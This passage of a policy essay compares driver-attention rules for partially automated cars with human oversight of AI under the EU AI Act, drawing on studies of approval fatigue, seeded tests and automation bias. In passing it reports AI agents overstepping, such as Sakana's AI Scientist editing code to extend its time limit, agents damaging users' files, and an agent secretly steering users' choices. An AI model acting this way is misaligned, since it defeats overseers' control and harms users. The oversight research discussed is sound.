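A study of Mazdas comes closer because it includes a feature that checks on the driver. HLDI (2025) compared six bundles of features on cars from model years 2015 to 2023, and one bundle differed from the next smaller one by adding Mazda's Driver Attention Alert. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the smallest bundle cut property damage claims by 13% and the largest by 39%. That gap can't be attributed to Driver Attention Alert alone, because the largest bundle also had pedestrian detection, automatic braking in reverse, and typically newer versions of the other features.

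Good evidence is scarce because crashes are rare. Suppose that drivers with weak monitoring have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and that better monitoring would prevent a fifth of those crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold, a study would need about 350 crashes in the weakly monitored group. That would take about 175 million miles of driving with weak monitoring, and another 175 million with better monitoring. By comparison, the drivers in the Tesla study covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on.

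Ford's customers have driven a billion hands-free miles, but the NTSB found that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes probably misses many of them, because it relies on reports from carmakers, which may never hear about some crashes. Ford learned of one BlueCruise crash from a message board and of another from an NTSB inquiry, since its cars did not transmit whether their airbags had deployed. Comparing carmakers is also risky, because a company whose cars report every airbag deployment will seem to have more crashes than one whose cars report none.

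The case for the rules therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how they should work. Distraction causes crashes and warnings interrupt distraction, so warnings should prevent crashes. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if the warnings reach the drivers who would otherwise have crashed, come early enough to prevent the crash, and do not encourage those drivers to look away more at other times.

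Such reasoning can still justify adopting a rule. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) puts US deaths related to distraction and drowsiness at about 16,000 a year, after correcting for underreporting. If warnings prevented only 5% of those deaths, they would save about 800 lives a year while causing some annoyance. But most of those deaths involve ordinary driving, so the estimate is stronger support for the EU's approach of warning all drivers than for rules specific to Level 2.

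### Tesla's 2023 recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 could have been a good natural experiment, because it changed the driver checks on about 2 million cars in a short time. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, after Teslas using it repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of other incidents. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, concluding that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. According to NHTSA, Tesla had conceded in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

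According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the remedy was a software update that the company would begin sending out around December 12, 2023, first to cars with a cabin camera and recent Autopilot hardware. The update was meant to improve the checks on the driver, and it added warnings on roads with intersections. Owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

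On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has fixed the defect. By then Tesla had reported 20 crashes involving updated cars. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the remedy in a letter dated May 6, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

NHTSA had also tested the update. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), it found no difference in when the warnings began between cars without the update and updated cars whose camera was covered. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA found no difference between the warnings before and after the recall, which goes further than the test did. With the camera covered, the car presumably relied on the steering wheel. The result shows that a driver could avoid the new checks by covering the camera, but not that the checks had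 no effect when the camera was uncovered. When Representative Krishnamoorthi asked in September 2026 whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with a blocked camera, a partial answer had been available for two years.

The 20 crashes are weak evidence about whether the update worked. Without knowing how many miles people drove on Autopilot before and after it, we can't tell whether 20 is more or fewer than expected. Even with the mileage, a count of 20 could come from a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31. A fair test would also need to separate the cars whose owners had opted in from the rest. As of May 2024, NHTSA had raised doubts about the remedy but had not ruled on it. The recall showed that a carmaker can change the monitoring on a whole fleet remotely, so trying out different limits and counting the crashes would be inexpensive.

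### Gaming, annoyance and false security

Even if better monitoring should work in principle, drivers may learn to do only the minimum that satisfies the sensor. The Tesla drivers did this, ending two-thirds of the reminders by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee. IIHS president David Harkey said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do".

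Drivers' ability to learn how the system responds can also work in the designer's favor. Lock-outs fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the driver who had the most became quicker to respond. Drivers who learn what the car will accept will also learn a stricter standard, such as a two-second look at the road. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster, and adapting them to each driver's record, though they note that this needs testing. This approach works only for behavior a sensor can check. If the car can detect only that drivers are facing the road, no schedule of reminders will teach them to think about it.

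Frequent alerts may also lead drivers to ignore the system or switch it off. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, a camera-based monitor that also works when the driver is steering by hand. Of these, 87% said they drove with it on always or most of the time. Only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts or annoyed them. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the past 30 days, and 28% ten or more. Drivers in the Tesla study also answered reminders as quickly at the end of the month as at the beginning, although reminders had become more common.

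That is encouraging, but only 1.7% of the owners whom Subaru invited completed the survey. Most were men over 60, and they may differ from the owners who didn't respond. The 4% also matter disproportionately, because drivers who get constant alerts are often the ones who look away most. False alarms cause some of the annoyance. About half of the owners who had received alerts they thought undeserved had been changing lanes, and 81% of those who had received drowsiness alerts said they had got one when they were not drowsy. Fewer false alarms would probably keep more of the worst drivers monitored than a louder chime would.

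The hardest objection to answer is that a monitor can make drivers less attentive, because a driver who trusts the car to chime may feel free to look away until it does. The Tesla drivers fit this pattern, since they let go of the wheel more as they learned how long they had before a reminder. But people also grow more distracted as they get used to the automation, as the first two groups of Volvo drivers seemed to, so the reminders may not be the cause. A carmaker could settle this by sending out software that gives randomly chosen cars shorter or longer limits, all within the law, and comparing how often their drivers look away between alerts. Until someone does, we can't rule out that a lenient monitor is worse than none.

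### Privacy

A camera that can tell whether a driver is looking at the road can also record who was driving and what they were doing. Insurers, employers and the police could use those recordings. Drivers who fear this use have a reason to cover the lens, which would leave them unmonitored.

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which requires both drowsiness and distraction warnings, limits the data these systems may keep. They may not continuously record or retain data beyond what they need to function. They must process it inside a closed system in the car, delete it immediately afterward, and never make it available to third parties. The regulation's preamble adds that safety systems of this kind should work without facial recognition. Subaru's DriverFocus, by contrast, recognizes registered drivers by their faces to set their seats and mirrors and to remember whether they have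 turned the monitoring off.

These limits fit the purpose well, since a car needs only the last few seconds of gaze to decide whether to warn the driver. Other personal data that a car's camera might collect, such as any the carmaker gathers to improve its Level 2 system, falls under the EU's general data protection law, which allows more uses if the company has a legal basis for them.

But strict deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators could work out what happened in San Antonio only because the Ford had stored five seconds of data on the driver's gaze and sent a record of its alerts to the company. In Philadelphia they had a photograph of the driver. A European investigator who had only the data from a compliant warning system would have no such record. EU crash recorders log whether safety systems were active, but not where the driver was looking.

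Studying whether monitoring reduces crashes in general raises fewer privacy problems, because researchers would not need data on anyone's face or gaze. Carmakers could report the miles driven, warnings given and crashes for each version of their software without identifying drivers.

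## How people assigned to oversee AI systems lapse

EU law requires a new car to warn a driver who looks down for too long. The EU's rules on human oversight of AI, which do not apply yet, will require the person who oversees a hiring system to be competent, trained and authorized, but will not require anyone to check whether that person is paying attention.

People who oversee AI systems can fail because they are not paying attention, like a driver looking at a phone, or because they cannot tell that the system is wrong even when they are watching it. Driver monitoring addresses only inattention, so its value as a model depends on how often inattention is the problem. That seems to differ between programmers, radiologists and public officials.

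### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and medical devices. The companies that supply these systems, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The oversight has to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which UN Regulation No. 171 also tells carmakers to guard against. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to:

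- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over other available evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses an AI system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It can otherwise organize the oversight as it likes. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

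Neither article requires anyone to measure whether the overseer is paying attention, or what share of the system's errors the overseer catches. The deployer must monitor the AI system but not the person watching it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough.

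When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, a stricter provision requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The Act's lack of a measurement rule is partly defensible. Drivers have a road to watch, but no single rule could specify where to look for everyone who oversees a hiring tool, a power grid or a face-matching system. A court might also decide that a system is only "effectively overseen" if someone can show that the oversight works. As written, though, the Act relies mainly on overseers' awareness of automation bias to counter it, and the Culver City driver took his eyes off the road even though he was aware of his car's limits.

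The duties were to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites slow preparation by national authorities and delays in the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one standard, on quality management.

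The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whereas now they only have to take measures to support staff in developing that understanding.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Some of the best recent data on human overseers comes from programming. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. It originally asked its user for permission before most actions that could change something. Article 14 generally does not cover these users, because ordinary programming is not among the high-risk uses above. But their job resembles the one it describes, since they see what the AI proposes and can stop it.

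Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3%, either because the agent proposed fewer bad commands or because users read them less.

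A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This may show that people scrutinize a proposal when they understand it and care about the result, although they may also reject a plan just because they want a different design.

To find out what users miss, Anthropic had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a separate AI check that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier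 had allowed, so the two together would have caught 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Inattention probably explains most of this drop, because people do not forget how to recognize a dangerous command within an hour. But even if the early rate had held throughout, testers would have caught only about 179 commands instead of 143, so fading attention cannot explain most of the misses. The testers may have approved prompts by habit from the start, as Tesla owners looked away as soon as they engaged Autopilot, or some may not have understood the commands.

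The testers probably did worse than programmers would at work, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and because they were paid to finish a session. Anthropic also published the result to support making its classifier the default, which it did that month for new sessions on several subscription plans. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live production systems. That advice assumes that people who know the stakes will read more carefully than the testers did, which is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

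People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Each action needed a participant's approval, and each of the 34 participants saw seven that went beyond what they had asked the agent to do. They approved 96 of these 238 actions (40%) and stopped the rest. The prevalence effect may be one reason, since bad actions were common here, while Anthropic's testers saw one per session. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

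Other users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Nearly all of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, that share passed 40% by the time people had used the tool for about 750 sessions.

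Experienced users may have learned that the agent is reliable, or may prefer to check the finished work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading too much into their approvals, which may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

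*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside the script. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, it cannot show how often approvals fail overall.

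Even a full description of an agent's action is sometimes not enough to judge it, because the information needed may lie outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a folder and later makes that folder public. Each step could be acceptable alone, and a user who reads the prompt for the second step closely but has forgotten the first would see nothing wrong.

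### Reading scans with AI advice

Radiologists using AI do look at the scans, because that is their job. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan once with an AI system's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

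*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting how suspicious each image looked, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Reader's experience | Harmless spots rated certainly normal, without AI | Same spots, with the AI's false alarm | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
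|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 23% | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 60% | 47% | 81% | 25% |
| High | 63% | 63% | 82% | 46% |

In the brain scan study, a false alarm made the least experienced readers much less sure that a harmless spot was normal. Becoming less sure is reasonable in itself, since an AI's alarm is some evidence, but these readers also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 spots, compared with 9 without the AI. The most experienced readers in the brain study were unaffected, but the accuracy of the most experienced readers in the mammogram study fell by nearly half. The brain study had only three readers in each group, so its result for experts is less certain.

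Experience reduced automation bias in both studies, which suggests that lack of skill is a large part of the cause. Novices read the same images as experts but could not tell when the AI was wrong. Inattention may also have contributed, because radiologists spent 24% less time on each brain scan with the AI's help, and some said the AI encouraged complacency. But they still averaged more than two minutes per scan, so a camera tracking their gaze would probably not have triggered a warning.

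Some people judge correctly and still follow the machine. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in radiology assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from an AI, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they had put an image in the correct category, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's wrong estimate. Two radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues gave a possible reason that more attention or skill would not fix. They said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm they doubted, because of the legal consequences if it turned out to be right.

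Despite these results, AI can help doctors make more accurate diagnoses. In the brain study, readers found 88% of real aneurysms without the AI's help and 97% with it, and the least experienced readers improved from 69% to 100%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the feedback helps on average if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so for them the AI must be right more than about 42% of the time.

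So an AI system can improve decisions overall while the person using it remains a poor check on its errors. This matters for Article 14, which is meant to reduce the risks that remain when the system fails. A hospital that measured only average accuracy could conclude that its oversight was working when the accuracy came mostly from the AI.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including an early draft of the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be free to depart from its advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that a person can catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes that people mostly cannot, and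 that these policies therefore do harm by making flawed tools look safe.

The evidence on officials, all from before 2022, shows that they sometimes trust automated tools too much and sometimes wrongly override them. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges often departed from risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. They frequently detained people whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

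The judges' behavior shows a problem with measuring oversight by how often people disagree with the machine. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that the human review is a formality. The judges would score very well by that measure. But the disagreement rate is a proxy, like torque on a steering wheel, and an overseer can disagree often while making decisions worse.

Green also reviewed the usual remedies and found little support for them. Explaining the algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes led them to trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system, which casts doubt on Article 14's reliance on awareness.

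Green's main example of oversight legitimizing flawed tools is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a risk score called COMPAS might be inaccurate and biased, but let courts use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. If judges cannot correct the score's errors, that condition protects nobody. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to the frontline worker who used it, making that worker what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

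Green proposes institutional oversight in place of human oversight. An agency would have to give a written justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green's evidence has exceptions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistaken scores from a tool that rated families for possible investigation. The algorithms Green discusses are also older and often less accurate than current ones. Better systems make fewer errors, but that could make the remaining ones harder to catch. Anthropic's testers in 2026 did no better than Green would have predicted.

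It is harder to show that human oversight legitimizes doubtful tools than to show that people review them poorly. *Loomis* shows that a court can treat human discretion as a reason to permit a doubtful tool, but not that the tool would have been banned otherwise or that human oversight rules usually have this effect. The argument doesn't depend on every official believing that review works, though. Once a law accepts the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard, an agency has less reason to find out whether the reviewer catches errors.

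### What effective oversight would take

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that it is too early to give up on human oversight, because critics and supporters have not agreed on what effective oversight is. They define effective oversight by four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet. The table matches these conditions to the AI Act, largely following their comparison.

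| Condition | What it means | Closest duty in the AI Act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does, or its effects | Ability to override or stop the system | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognize a risk and choose a response | Understanding the system and interpreting its output | The prompt does not show what a command will do |
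| Self-control | The overseer can stay attentive and act on a decision | Awareness of automation bias, in part | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Almost none | The overseer is also a manager who gains from approving quickly |

Sterz and colleagues treat self-control, which an inattentive overseer lacks, as a separate condition from epistemic access, which is having the knowledge to judge the situation. They note that self-control often comes first, since an overseer who is not paying attention will not learn much about the situation. But a well-rested, motivated reviewer who studies every case can still lack the knowledge to see that one is wrong.

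The framework also covers the doctors who followed advice they doubted. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may choose not to override it if they believe they could not explain the decision well. They would still have the power to intervene, but their intentions would no longer fit the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and adds advice from research on work design, such as making the overseer's contribution feel meaningful, on the grounds that people who find the job satisfying are more likely to want to do it well.

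The four conditions are an incomplete answer to Green. They describe what oversight needs in order to work, while Green's objection is that those needs usually go unmet. Sterz and colleagues offer no new data, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. But their conditions make Green's objection more precise by separating two problems that the claim "people cannot oversee algorithms" combines. Judges have the power to override a risk score, but the evidence suggests they lack a reliable way to know when to do it. Many users who let an agent run unchecked could have judged at least some of its actions if they had looked.

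Both sides would want evidence of how well a particular overseer does a particular job, and they differ mainly on what should happen before that evidence exists. Green would keep the algorithm out of government decisions until then. The AI Act will let a deployer use a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements once the deployer has assigned suitable people to oversee it, without first showing how many errors those people catch.

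The four conditions also help explain why car regulators can concentrate on attention. A Level 2 driver has a brake pedal, can recognize a stopped truck, and wants to avoid it, so three of the conditions are usually met and the one that fails is self-control.

Gaze is an imperfect guide to what a driver has seen, and it is a poorer guide when an overseer is searching an image or a document for one kind of problem. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for small growths on lung scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average growth, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists did not notice it, although they were looking at the scan and concentrating on finding growths.

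Unlike most drivers, a bank employee who reviews an AI system's credit decisions may have little real authority to reverse a decision, no independent way to tell whether it is right, and a target for the number of files to close each day. Even if a camera showed that the employee had read every file, the bank would not know whether a careful reader would have found a mistake. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejected may never learn of the error.

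## Which driver rules carry over to AI oversight

Several writers have used partially automated cars to explain what goes wrong when people oversee AI. *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024), a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, warns that the automated "co-pilots" now reaching coders and doctors invite the same complacency as these cars. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines overreliance through case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliner cockpits and missile defense. An automation expert who had just been at NHTSA, and had urged the US Senate to regulate AI in cars as early as 2016, wrote IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, compares the person overseeing an AI system to Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's test operator in Tempe, and calls such a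 person a "liability sponge".

In these comparisons the car is mainly a warning. Whether the rules written for cars would also work as a remedy depends on the argument behind them, which regulators seldom state in full. Reconstructed and applied to AI, it has five premises:

1. Overseers lapse in predictable ways.
2. Something measurable can stand in for their attention.
3. An overseer who is paying attention would usually catch the failure.
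4. There is time to act, and a safe state to fall back to.
5. Someone can impose the rule on whoever builds the system.

Where all five premises hold, the builder should have to detect lapses and design a response to them. A Level 2 car on a highway comes close to meeting all five. AI oversight jobs vary widely, and some fail a premise that driving meets, while others meet the premises better than driving does.

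### Whether overseers of AI lapse predictably

This premise carries over best. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and a more recent experiment also supports it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, wrong and failed the visible checks in two, and wrong but passed the checks in two. People fixed only 28 of the 71 defects of this last kind for which the researchers had a result.

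People were more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is uncertain, but it fits the 1993 simulator experiment in which steady automation made people check less carefully within about 20 minutes.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to make sure that users understand a system's limits, but one of their own examples suggests that understanding is not enough. Few users can have known more about Tesla's Autopilot than Jon McNeill, then the company's president. Yet after testing it in 2016, he admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in calls and messages.

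Overseers of AI can also lapse because they have too much to check, which is rarely a problem for a driver on an empty highway. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth says that overload and boredom call for almost opposite remedies. A compliance officer who waves through pre-sorted transactions all day needs more to do, while a programmer supervising several agents needs less. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, which suggested that productivity may start to decline once people use four or more AI tools at once. For someone in that position, a warning chime is one more thing to deal with, and a limit on the number of agents per person would probably help more.

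Unlike lane-centering systems, language models can produce fluent explanations of their work, with caveats that sound like careful self-checking. Hallsworth argues that this tempts people to relax the suspicion they would otherwise develop.

### What could serve as gaze

Looking at a contract or a long code change is weak evidence of checking it, because the line that matters could be anywhere.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measurements reliably distinguished the silent defects participants fixed from the ones they missed, and neither did participants' confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

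People did spend longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 minutes where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in checking time was smaller. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62% against 43%, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated keystrokes as a sign of engagement could have ranked the better reviews lower.

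*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several measures of this kind. The first two columns of the table follow its proposals, and the drawbacks in the last column are mostly inference.

| Measure | Sign of a lapse | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Time falls while approvals stay level, or does not rise for complex work | An unattended window looks like careful reading |
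| Evidence opened | The reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise | People can open a file without reading it |
| Disagreement with the AI | Rejections become rarer over time | The AI may have improved, and some rejections are mistakes |
| Seeded test cases | The reviewer misses a known error | Results come slowly and cover only the kinds of error someone planted |

The time an overseer spends on a review, whether they open the evidence and how often they disagree with the AI are indirect measures of oversight, as gaze is of a driver's attention. A seeded test case, which places a known error among real items, directly tests whether the overseer catches it. Car regulators have no comparable test for drivers on the road. AI oversight can use one because an error planted in a document harms nobody as long as someone removes it before the document goes out.

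### When attention is not enough

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed silent defects despite checking the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. They checked something relevant to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and recognized it in 30. Many of the failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

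Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern matches the radiology studies, in which a wrong AI misled novices most easily. A monitor that kept beginners' eyes on the code would have helped little.

Even for drivers, attention is a weaker safeguard than the rules suggest. The Irish Times describes a test-track study by Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behavior specialist at Volvo Cars, in which distraction alerts kept employees' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Almost 30% of the employees still let the car drive into an object. They said afterward that they had seen it and trusted the car to deal with it.

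In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to list what an overseer needs: knowledge of the system, the ability to see what it does, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They note that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. By these criteria, a radiologist with the scan on screen is fairly close to a driver, while a manager who approves a plan from the AI's own summary is much further away. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor.

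This premise can also become less true over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, because that ability comes from drafting. Drivers lose some skill too, but recognizing a stopped truck does not take years of practice.

More monitoring is the wrong response when reviewers' attention is not the problem, so an employer needs to know whether it is. One test, inferred from the laboratory work, is to give reviewers a batch of cases, tell them it contains errors, and give them no other work at the same time. In the 1993 simulator, people who had only the automation to watch caught its failures very efficiently. Reviewers who do well on the test batch but badly in daily work are having lapses of attention. Those who do badly in both lack the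 knowledge or evidence to judge, and need training, better information or a different job.

### Time to act, and a safe place to stop

Much AI oversight allows more time than driving does. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a drive can go from normal to fatal in a handful of seconds, while a supervising driver who has stopped paying attention can need tens of seconds to regain awareness of the situation. A person reviewing a loan refusal can take an hour. An agent that waits for permission before running a command has usually changed nothing yet, so waiting is safe.

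That advantage disappears when agents act first and people review later. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later. Somebody was paying attention for most of that time, so an attention monitor would not have shortened the delay much. A rule on how quickly a reviewer must be able to stop the agent would have been more relevant.

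A high volume of flags can also use up the time people have to respond. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, people would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to keep up with agents that were still running.

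Stopping has its own risks. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, just as a car halted in the middle lane becomes a hazard to the cars behind it. It may also matter who controls the stop, because a pause that the agent can rewrite is not a reliable safe state. Passi and Singh recount that when Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist research system in 2024, some experiments ran past the time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

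### Who could impose the rule

A carmaker builds the automation, the driver camera and the software that links them, and an authority can refuse approval for the whole car. With AI, one company may train the model, a second may build it into a hiring tool, and a third may employ the person who oversees it. The second company can record review times and plant test cases, but only the third can give the reviewer fewer files. The AI Act splits the duties in a similar way. Passi and Singh want builders to make an agent's work easy to inspect, and employers to give people the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

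As a first step for companies that train the most advanced models, Pistillo and colleagues propose that CAISSI, a US center for AI standards, develop a reporting standard. It would include the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies could publish the results in the safety reports that California and New York already require, or send them to the government in confidence. They would have to disclose their results but not reach a minimum score. Published scores could still influence buyers, as Euro NCAP's stars do, if all the companies measured them the same way.

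Amazon instead prefers "accountability end to end", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Whoever deploys an agent answers for an outage it causes, even without having approved each step. That gives people a reason to be careful about which agents they deploy, but it is less likely to keep them alert when little is happening, for the same reasons that blame works badly on drivers.

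### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has long used seeded testing. Threat image projection software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. The system records each hit and miss, and the EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

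Regulators also assume that screeners will tire. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows people to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. The limit applies to everyone, whether or not a lapse has been detected. Some projection data support it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, cites a study in which screeners' hit rate under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster.

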